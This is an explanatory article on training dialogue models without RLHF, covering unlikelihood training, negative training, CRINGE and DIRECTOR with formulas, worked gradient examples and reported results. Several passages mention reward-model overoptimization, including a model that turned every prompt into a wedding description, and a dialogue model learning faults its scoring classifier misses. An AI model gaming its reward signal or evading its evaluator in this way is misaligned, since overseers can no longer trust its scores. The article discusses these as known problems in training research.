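# Alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback for training dialogue models

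## What RLHF does, and what a substitute must supply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people approve of. Developers collect human judgements of the model's replies, fit a second network to predict those judgements, and then train the model to give replies that the second network rates highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls RLHF the canonical approach to aligning large language models. The alternatives aim at similar behaviour by simpler means. Some add a loss that lowers the probability of bad replies, and some filter or label the text a model trains on. Others continue training on selected good replies, or learn directly from comparisons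 between two replies.

### Prediction and imitation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce a reply, it picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

Pretraining sets these probabilities from a very large body of text. The usual objective is maximum likelihood: adjust the model's parameters θ until the text in the collection is as probable as possible. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

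$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where π_θ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Since the probabilities must sum to one, raising the token that did occur lowers the others taken together, but nothing in the formula singles out a particular token as one to avoid.

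Pretraining produces a model of what people write, including their mistakes and insults. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this problem objective mismatch, because training rewards capturing the statistics of language, while users want help with their own goals. As Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out, a pretrained model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in real text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should contain the fact that people believe it, but should not repeat the misconception in half of its answers.

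Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest repair. Developers keep the same loss but switch to pairs of an instruction and a good reply, such as a request for a limerick about a pelican followed by the limerick (Raschka, *LLM Training*). The datasets are small because somebody has to write each reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the SFT stage of InstructGPT used a team of about 40 contractors and roughly 13,000 training prompts, with 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out replies stopped improving after the first pass, but human ratings kept rising with further passes, so even within SFT the likelihood of reference replies is a poor guide to what people like.

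### RLHF in three steps

The first step of RLHF is SFT itself. It gives a starting model whose replies are good enough to be worth comparing.

In the second step people compare replies, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives a reply a number predicting how much people would approve of it. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the reward of reply y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

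$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad r_i = r(x, y_i)$$

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. The formula also assumes a single scale of quality. Raheja and Pochhi object that human preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators disagree with one another, neither of which a single score can represent.

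Write y_w for the reply that the annotator preferred and y_l for the one that lost. The reward model's loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

which falls as the winner's score pulls ahead of the loser's. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine replies at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, over 33,000 prompts. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. That looks low until one sees that the labellers agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons.

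The third step trains the policy, which is the dialogue model seen as a probability distribution over replies. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model π_ref. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over replies sampled from the policy. A reply that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model incurs a penalty of 2.3β. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always give the highest-scoring reply to each prompt.

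A reply is sampled as a string of discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through that sampling, so developers use reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples replies from the current policy and compares their scores with the predictions of a separate network, the value function. It raises the probability of replies that score better than predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, because one large step based on noisy scores can ruin it.

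InstructGPT's results made RLHF well known. Labellers preferred the replies of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

### Why people looked for something else

PPO in this form uses four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value function), and the policy has to generate new replies throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues give both as reasons to avoid it. The algorithm is also sensitive to its settings, and Raheja and Pochhi call it "notoriously unstable". InstructGPT's developers found that training could be unstable even before reinforcement learning began, when they trained a 175-billion-parameter reward model, so they used a 6-billion-parameter one for every policy.

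The deeper worry is that the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and then scores replies unlike any in that set. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that it will score some of them inaccurately. Training the policy to raise its score pushes it towards replies that the reward model overrates. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the predicted reward keeps rising, while the real quality of its replies rises for a time and then falls. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports that an early OpenAI model, rewarded for positive sentiment, ended up turning every prompt into a description of a wedding party.

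In 2023, people argued publicly about whether RLHF was worth the trouble. Paul Christiano, who had led early RLHF work on language models at OpenAI, wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same reception if it had been trained on good dialogues with supervised learning. He had seen comparisons between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained with supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, and judged the difference real but modest. One commenter replied that RLHF accounted for nearly all the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that good supervised data would have been much harder to produce, especially data that kept a chatbot from saying controversial things.

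The commenter later pointed to Sydney, the misbehaving chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. Simon Willison quotes Gwern Branwen's guess that Sydney never went through OpenAI's RLHF. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Another participant guessed that RLHF and supervised training differ little in producing good replies and more in avoiding bad ones.

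Nobody in that exchange had a controlled test. The InstructGPT experiments come closer, because the SFT and RLHF models share a base model and a team of labellers. The RLHF model won 73.4% of comparisons against the SFT model. But the RLHF model had also learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the SFT model never used, so the figure reflects both reinforcement learning and the additional, different kind of feedback. A substitute that used the same rankings might have produced much of the same gain.

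### Kinds of feedback

A substitute can draw on several kinds of human judgement:

- a written reply, which shows the model one good answer
- binary feedback, a label of good or bad on a single reply
- a pairwise preference, a label saying which of two replies to the same prompt is better
- free text, in which a person explains what is wrong with a reply

Written replies take the most labour, and ranking replies is probably easier than writing them, as Raschka notes. However, a pairwise preference does not show whether both replies are bad. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta had annotators also rate how much better the preferred reply was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". This recovers some of the lost information but still gives no absolute measure of quality.

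Free-text comments carry the most information per judgement but are the hardest to turn into a loss. The method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) has a language model use the comment to write several revisions of its first reply, then fine-tunes on the revision that best incorporates the comment. This requires a model that can act on criticism. On a test that asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 350 million parameters succeeded 1% of the time.

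### What RLHF supplies

RLHF adds information about bad replies that imitating good replies does not provide. Training the reward model lowers its score for the losing reply in each pair, and PPO then makes low-scoring replies less probable. Goldberg argues on theoretical grounds that this matters because a learner who sees only correct examples can settle on a wrong rule if the teacher leaves out the cases that would expose it. A learner who can also propose answers and be told when they are wrong will find the error. Adding more human-written replies does not supply these corrections.

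RLHF also trains the model on its own replies. Goldberg, who credits the argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, thinks this matters most for questions of fact. If a human-written answer contains a fact that the pretrained model never stored, imitating that answer trains the model to make confident statements without knowing whether they are true. Developers cannot prevent this by choosing the questions carefully, because they do not know which facts the model has stored. Training discourages such statements if the model writes its own answers and a scorer marks down invented ones.

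The argument holds only if the scorer can recognise an invented answer. In practice, a model that never says "I don't know" also gives the scorer no such reply to reward. InstructGPT invented material about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), but on tasks where the answer should stay within a supplied text, so the result is not direct evidence about stored knowledge. Goldberg counts any training on externally scored answers as reinforcement learning, so the argument supports practice with a scorer but leaves open whether the algorithm has to be PPO.

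The last ingredient is a limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the replies on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Even with this penalty, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in further training on pretraining text, which acts as a second limit by keeping the policy close to ordinary language.

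SFT on human-written replies supplies none of these directly, and the proposed substitutes supply different combinations of them. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies from the model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, so it uses the model's own replies but does not change the model's parameters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairwise preferences with a loss that needs no separate reward model. It uses the losing replies and keeps the reference model, but in its standard form it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

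### How experiments measure success

Much of the older dialogue research reports word-overlap F1, which compares a reply with one that a person wrote. Precision P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The measure takes little compute but ignores meaning. Against the reference "The capital is Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 0.40 and the reply "The capital is Rome" scores 0.75. Good replies also score lower when their wording differs from the reference.

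Other experiments pass replies to a classifier, a network trained to detect a fault such as toxicity or self-contradiction, and report the share of replies it accepts. Papers often call this figure classifier accuracy, although it measures the dialogue model and assumes the classifier's verdicts are correct. That assumption is riskiest when the same classifier, or one trained on the same labels, also supplied the training signal, since the dialogue model may have learned to produce faults the classifier misses. Human ratings help check the classifier. For InstructGPT, labellers rated replies to 1,729 prompts for toxicity, alongside the scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater.

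Win rate is how often a judge prefers a model's reply to a fixed opponent's. It comes closer to what users care about, but it depends heavily on the opponent, so a high figure may mean only that the opponent was poor. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Win rate also depends on the judges' habits, such as a liking for long answers, and on their instructions. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

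These measures all describe typical behaviour on prompts chosen in advance. In red-teaming, testers look for the worst case instead, acting as adversaries to try to draw out harmful replies. A successful attack proves that the model has a fault, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the outcome depends on the testers' skill, time and choice of attacks. Success rates from different red teams are hard to compare for the same reason.

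## Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for unwanted tokens to the ordinary likelihood loss. The developer marks some tokens as unwanted at each position in a text, and the loss falls as the model gives them less probability. The method needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, but it does need a way to identify the unwanted tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) proposed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. Later that year, *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller et al., 2019) applied it to dialogue.

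### The loss and its gradient

Let C_t be the set of unwanted tokens at position t. Welleck and colleagues add a penalty for each of them to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The weight α scales the penalty. With α = 1, an unwanted token adds 4.6 to the loss if its probability is 0.99, 0.69 if its probability is 0.5, and 0.01 if its probability is 0.01.

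The effect on the model is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores that the model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. Take one unwanted token with probability p, and let p_i be the probability of some other token i. The gradient of −log(1 − p) is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{\text{unwanted}}} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} = -\,p\,\frac{p_i}{1-p}$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, which lowers the unwanted token's logit and raises all the others. The increases add up to p, the unwanted token's probability, and each is proportional to its token's current probability.

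Suppose there are four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and A is unwanted. The penalty lowers A's logit by 0.5 and raises those of B, C and D by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Now suppose C comes next in the training text. The likelihood term raises C's logit by 0.85 and lowers those of A, B and D by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. With α = 1, the combined changes are −1 for A, +1 for C and zero for B and D. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the logits.

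| Token | Before | After the penalty alone | After penalty and likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (unwanted) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| C (next in the text) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The penalty alone makes B the most likely token because B was already second, while adding the likelihood term makes C the most likely. The exact zeros for B and D occur only when the unwanted token's probability is p = 0.5. Below 0.5, the combined loss lowers the logits of B and D, and above 0.5 it raises them. In a real network, all the logits depend on shared parameters, so a training step also changes predictions at other positions.

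*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the same gradient and calls it unstable because the factor p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p nears 1. But that factor multiplies p_i, which cannot exceed 1 − p, so no logit's gradient is larger than 1. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves a more general result. If the unwanted tokens have total probability m, the absolute values of the gradients of −log(1 − m) with respect to the logits sum to 2m. The push against unwanted tokens therefore weakens as their total probability falls.

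### Lowering log p instead

A simpler alternative is to minimise the log-probability of the unwanted text. The gradient of log p is 1 − p on the unwanted logit and −p_i on each of the others. At p = 0.5 this equals the unlikelihood gradient, which is why the two losses behave identically in the four-token example. At p = 0.01 the gradients differ by a factor of 99, with 0.01 on the unwanted logit for unlikelihood and 0.99 for log p. Log p also has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by shrinking a probability that is already negligible.

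He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used this form a few months before the unlikelihood paper. Their dialogue models were small recurrent networks trained on Ubuntu support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles. They wrote a list of 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that would elicit them. On the Ubuntu and subtitle data, a reply counted as a hit if the search found an input that made every word of the reply more probable than the average word of a real reply. For each hit, they took a training step to lower the reply's log-probability, then an ordinary likelihood step on normal data.

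On the Ubuntu data the hit rate fell from 16.4% to zero, and on a separate list of similar replies it fell from 12.6% to 2%, so the training carried over to sentences it had not covered. The subtitle model was harder to fix. Its hit rate on the separate list fell from 36.6% to 12.2%, and its perplexity rose from 70.8 to 77.9. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 70 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 70 tokens.) Adding paraphrases of the malicious replies to the training list brought the hit rate down to 6%.

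The same method also reduced dull replies. On the telephone data, the most common reply fell from 37.4% of the model's output to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in the human data. However, some of the new replies had nothing to do with the input.

Tianxing He and James Glass stopped lowering the probability of a malicious reply once it no longer counted as a hit, and that of a dull reply once it was rare enough. These manually set thresholds serve the same purpose as the gradient of the unlikelihood loss, which shrinks as the penalized text becomes less likely.

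In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe no such threshold for their "unlikelihood" baseline. They cite Welleck for it, but their appendix defines it as maximising log p of the preferred reply while minimising log p of the losing one, with a weight of up to 1 on the second term. They kept the baseline in an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews. On summaries of Reddit posts it produced long strings of the word "when", and they left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons. They blame "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*", which fits the gradient of log p. Their result is often relevant to people who want a simple way to use losing replies, but they did not test −log(1 − p) on these pairs.

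### Repetition in ordinary text

The original experiments dealt with repetition, which a program can detect without human labels. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In its continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. One continuation of a sentence about languages in a song ended up repeating "Portuguese" over and over.

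"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" selects unwanted tokens at two levels. At the token level, every earlier token in the passage is unwanted unless it is the true next token. This is crude but adds almost no computation. At the sequence level, the model writes a continuation of 100 tokens, and the loss penalises the tokens in it that belong to a repeated sequence. Token-level training reduced repeats to 28%, and 1,500 further updates that included the sequence-level penalty reduced them to 6%. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

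Crowdworkers preferred the final unlikelihood model's continuations to those of the likelihood-trained model 82% of the time. In a fairer comparison, the likelihood-trained model used nucleus sampling, which avoids loops by picking at random among the more probable tokens. Crowdworkers then preferred the unlikelihood model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

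The sequence-level penalty also worked on GPT-2, which others had pretrained, cutting repeats from 51% to 4%. The resulting model predicted text somewhat less accurately than one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles, with a perplexity of 18.5 compared to 15.8.

Part of the benefit of unlikelihood training did not depend on penalising repeated tokens specifically. In a control experiment, the loss penalised a random tenth of the tokens in the model's own continuations, repeated or not, and repeats still fell from 43% to 25%. A greedy continuation consists of the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, so penalising any of them makes its predictions less confident, which probably helps it to break out of loops.

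### Four faults of dialogue models

Li and colleagues started from a model with eight encoder and eight decoder layers, pretrained on about 2.2 billion examples of Reddit comments and the threads before them. They fine-tuned it on several dialogue tasks with the likelihood loss plus a penalty, and gave each unwanted token its own weight β as well as the overall α. They chose the unwanted tokens in four ways:

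- for copying, tokens in the model's reply that belong to a word sequence already in the context
- for repetition, tokens that belong to a word sequence already in the reply itself
- for overused words, every token of the model's reply, with a weight that grows with how much more often the model uses it than people do
- for contradictions, every token of a reply that a dataset marks as contradicting something said earlier

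Researchers tested the copying and repetition penalties on three tasks. In one of them, ConvAI2, speakers chat while playing a persona given in a short description. On this task, training with both penalties cut the share of word sequences copied from the context by 69% (from .1131 to .0352) and the share repeated within the reply, called label repetition, by 89% (from .0210 to .0023). Word-overlap F1 fell slightly, from .199 to .193.

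Repetition was much worse on ELI5, which asks for long answers to questions. The likelihood-trained model had a repetition score of .617, against .010 for people, and the repetition penalty reduced it to .055. F1 rose from .130 to .183, and human judges significantly preferred the penalized model's answers in 150 comparisons. The gains were this large partly because the baseline was so poor.

The third task, Wizard of Wikipedia, gives the model encyclopedia passages to talk about. The likelihood-trained model copied 44% of its word sequences from the context, compared with 16% for people. The copying penalty reduced the model's copying to 23% but raised repetition within the reply from .014 to .037. Using both penalties gave a compromise, with copying at 31% and repetition at .009.

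To study overused words, Li and colleagues sorted the ConvAI2 vocabulary into four classes, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human usage. The table gives each class's share of the words in the replies.

| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | |
| Likelihood only | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
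| Penalty, α = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 |
| Penalty, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 |
| Penalty, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |

The strongest penalty brought frequent words down to the human rate, but most of their lost share went to medium-frequency words, which then exceeded the human rate. At α = 10, the two rare classes shrank. This is expected from the gradient, which raises the probability of already probable tokens the most. Human judges still preferred the models with the vocabulary penalty to the likelihood-trained one when asked which they would rather talk to for a long conversation.

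### Contradictions

Contradictions are harder to target because no program can find them by comparing strings of words. Li and colleagues used a dataset of dialogue sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. They applied the likelihood loss to the first two kinds and the unlikelihood loss to every token of about 110,000 contradicting sentences.

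Before unlikelihood training, the model predicted contradictions more easily than neutral replies, with perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7. The paper attributes this to the many words a contradicting sentence shares with the sentence it contradicts. Given a neutral reply and a contradicting one, the model assigned the neutral reply the lower perplexity only 18% of the time before training and 78% after. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, while that of neutral replies rose only slightly, to 39.4, and perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 dialogue went from 11.4 to 11.9.

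The effect of unlikelihood training depended on what the speaker had already said, so the model had not simply learned to avoid certain words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker who said that they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 after one who did.

The effect was weaker with full dialogues than with single sentences. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model favoured the neutral reply 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. Both tests measure how the model ranks sentences from the dataset. A model could do well on them and still contradict itself in its own replies, if its contradictions differ from those in the dataset.

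### Harmless words in bad replies

When a whole reply is labeled as bad, unlikelihood training also penalizes its harmless words. It can even push these down more than the harmful ones, because the gradient is larger for words the model considers more probable. Suppose the reply is "I hate you", and the model gives "hate" a probability of 0.01 after "I", and "you" a probability of 0.6 after "I hate". The penalty pushes the logit of "you" down by 0.6, but that of "hate", the word that makes the reply bad, by only 0.01.

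Minimising log p gives "hate" the larger push, but it also lowers the probability of common words. He and Glass found that words that recurred in their malicious list sometimes became improbable even in ordinary text, so they stopped applying the negative gradient to six of them (you, I, me, are, to, do) and to the marker that ends a reply. In the experiment on dull replies, the end marker occurred in every negative example, so the model learned not to stop and produced long, ungrammatical replies. Reducing the marker's negative gradient to a tenth fixed this, while removing it made the replies extremely short.

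Good examples can also keep harmless words probable if they use those words in similar places. In the "I love running" example, the reply is bad in one context and good in another, so the likelihood loss keeps its words probable in general. The problem also goes away when every token in the negative example is wrong. Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, worked on translation models that answer in the wrong language. They made negative examples by attaching the wrong language tag to a correct translation, so that every word was in the wrong language for its tag. On one benchmark, WMT-5, output in the wrong language fell by 60.0%, and BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, rose by 9.1 points.

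Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, try to pick out the harmful tokens automatically. Their model solves a mathematics problem and then writes an instruction that would make a solver reason badly, for example carelessly. A frozen copy of the model scores each token of the solution with and without that instruction. The loss penalises a token only if the instruction makes it more probable, and in proportion to the increase. They also replace −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), whose gradient on the penalised token's logit is greatest at p = 2/3 and vanishes as p nears 1. The vanishing gradient protects punctuation and other tokens to which the model rightly gives a high probability.

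The method, with an added term that keeps the model close to its starting point, raised Qwen3 models' average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 at 4 billion and 6.0 at 8 billion. Without that term, the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed partway through training, so a softer penalty was not enough by itself. It is also unclear how well the method isolates bad reasoning. Pei and colleagues got competitive gains on the 4-billion-parameter model when they replaced the careless instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, which resembles the use of random penalties in the original repetition experiments.

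### What replaces the unwanted token

Critics also object that the loss lowers the probability of one token without choosing another to replace it. This is true where the penalty acts alone, as it does on the model's own replies and on contradicting sentences. Where the training text supplies a correct next token, the likelihood term raises that token's probability, as it does for C in the four-token example. When the penalty acts alone, the model's next-best guess gains the most probability. In the example, B starts six times as probable as D and ends nearly eight times as probable. If B is another insult, the model will now prefer it until somebody penalises that too. The Wizard of Wikipedia result, where less copying came with more repetition, looks like a case of this.

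Other researchers report that models replace penalized text with rare, strange text. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) say in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* that training against frequent replies misses rare dull replies and introduces rare meaningless ones. According to *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026), models trained with a repetition penalty switched to rare words, which improved the repetition score but made the text disjointed.

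The set of unwanted tokens probably explains this result, which seems to conflict with a gradient that favours probable tokens. If every earlier word in a passage is unwanted, the set soon includes most common words, leaving the uncommon ones to gain probability. Which tokens replace the unwanted ones therefore depends on both the model's own ranking and what the developer leaves out of the set. CRINGE, a later loss for bad examples, addresses this problem by contrasting each unwanted token with a specific alternative.

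### Uses in 2026

Researchers have also tried the loss in pretraining, but recently they have mostly used it in fine-tuning, to correct faults that a program can locate. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* trains a model to turn sentences into formal expressions. At each position, it checks the model's 32 most probable tokens against a grammar and penalises the total probability of those that the grammar forbids. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) uses the token-level loss as a comparison method for reducing repetition in large language models pruned to make them smaller.

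*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements on a current model family. It studies on-policy self-distillation, in which a model solves a problem and learns to match the predictions of a frozen copy that can see the reference solution. Models trained this way sometimes fall into loops and write until they run out of tokens. The researchers collected such loops from the model's earlier answers and applied the original unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), to the third appearance of each repeated passage.

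On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, adding this penalty alone cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 7.55% to 2.92%. Accuracy on competition mathematics hardly changed, from 22.99% to 23.66%. A separate loss, which teaches the model when to stop, raised accuracy to 26.34% without the penalty and to 27.82% with it. Accuracy rose further, to 28.38%, when the loops came from a model that had already gone through self-distillation and so made more typical mistakes. The full method's advantage over plain self-distillation shrank with model size, from 4.84 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.32 at 8 billion, but the penalty was tested by itself only on the smallest model.

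## Learning from replies marked good or bad

A program can find a repeated phrase, but a person has to judge whether a reply is rude, wrong or beside the point. The simplest such judgement is binary feedback, a label of good or bad. In 2022 researchers at Meta AI proposed two ways to train on these labels without reinforcement learning. CRINGE is a loss that contrasts each token of a bad reply with another token the model might have written. DIRECTOR is a model with a second output that estimates whether each possible next token belongs to a good reply. The same researchers collected labels from paid testers and from the public, and in that work the source of the labels often affected the results more than the algorithm did.

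### An alternative for each bad token

A bad reply usually comes without a correction, so the data do not show which token should have stood in place of each bad one. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, use the model's own guess. At each position they take the model's k most probable tokens, leaving out the bad one, and pick one of them at random in proportion to its probability. If s_bad and s_alt are the logits of the bad token and the alternative, the loss is

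$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alt}}}\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with two tokens in place of two replies. It equals 0.69 when the logits are equal and approaches zero as the alternative pulls ahead. Good replies get the ordinary likelihood loss, and a weight α sets how much the bad ones count. (A later variant, Pairwise CRINGE, works on pairs of replies.)

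The gradient lowers the bad token's logit and raises the alternative's by the same amount, p_bad/(p_bad + p_alt), and leaves the other logits unchanged. In the four-token unlikelihood example, with A unwanted and k = 2, the alternative is B two times in three and C otherwise. The amount is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 with B and 0.5/0.65 = 0.77 with C. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the logits.

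| Token | Before | If B is the alternative | If C is the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (unwanted) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The method never directly raises D's probability because D is never among the top two. This should guard against the rare, strange words that some researchers found after unlikelihood training.

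CRINGE's push also depends on how probable the bad token is relative to the alternative. Unlikelihood barely penalizes a bad token with probability 0.01, but CRINGE gives it a push of 0.5 if the alternative is equally improbable, as can happen where many continuations are plausible. CRINGE still penalizes harmless words in bad replies. Suppose the bad reply is "I hate you", and after "I hate" the model gives "you" a probability of 0.6 and the alternative, "it", a probability of 0.1. CRINGE then gives the logit of "you" a downward push of 0.86.

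The alternative may itself be bad. If B is another insult, CRINGE promotes it more strongly than unlikelihood does, to 0.55 instead of 0.43. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model good enough to offer reasonable alternatives. Their training loop gives them a chance to catch the cases where it does not:

1. Fine-tune the model on the good and bad replies.
2. Have it write new replies to the training prompts.
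3. Label these with a classifier fitted to the original labels.
4. Add them to the data and train again.

If the model has switched to insult B, the classifier can mark B as bad in the next round. The classifier serves the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF, but the dialogue model generates new replies only between rounds, and each round is ordinary training on a fixed set. Adolphs and colleagues ran at most two rounds.

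### A second output that scores each token

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, leave the language-modelling loss as it is and put the bad examples to use elsewhere. They attach a second output layer, or head, to the network. The usual head gives each possible next token a probability. The new one gives each token a separate number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that a reply continuing with that token is good. Labelled replies train the new head, with the label of the whole reply copied to each of its tokens. When the model writes, it combines the two:

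$$P(x_t) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\cdot\;P_{\text{good}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{\gamma}$$

Suppose the new head gives A a 10% chance of being good and the other three tokens 90%. With γ = 1, A falls from 0.50 to 0.10, while B, C and D rise to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. With γ = 5, the setting of the best safety model, A's probability falls almost to zero. B, C and D stay in the same proportion to one another because the new head rates them equally. Developers can change γ after training, whereas changing α in CRINGE requires training again. Setting γ = 0 restores the plain language model.

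Earlier methods also used a classifier to steer a model as it wrote, but the classifier was a separate network that had to run on each candidate token. Two of these methods, FUDGE and PACER, took 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per reply in the safety test. DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds, and the model without steering took 0.23. DIRECTOR is faster than FUDGE and PACER because its two heads share one network and the classifier head scores the whole vocabulary in one pass.

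Perplexity rose slightly in some experiments, presumably because the two tasks now share the same layers. Freezing those layers avoids the problem but weakens the classifier, which lowered the share of safe replies from 90.3% to 77.5%. Another difficulty is that the training text has only one token at each position, so only one of the new head's thousands of outputs gets a label. Adding a term that pulls the unlabelled outputs towards 0.5 raised the share of safe replies to 93.3%.

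DIRECTOR also reduces repetition, using labels that a program can supply. On a measure of repeated word sequences, GPT-2 scored 74.8, token-level unlikelihood training 32.1 and the best DIRECTOR variant 20.5. Sequence-level unlikelihood training scored lower, at 16.3, but it has to generate text throughout training.

### Tests on abuse and contradiction

Adolphs and colleagues compared the methods on BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter dialogue model that Meta had trained on Reddit, where people often answer insults with insults. To test safety, they prompted the model with abusive comments from Wikipedia and used a classifier to decide whether each reply was safe. To test for contradictions, they used another classifier to check whether each reply fitted what the speaker had said before. They also measured word-overlap F1 on friendly ConvAI2 conversations to check that the model could still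 chat.

| | Safe replies | F1 | Non-contradictory replies | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bad examples | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 |
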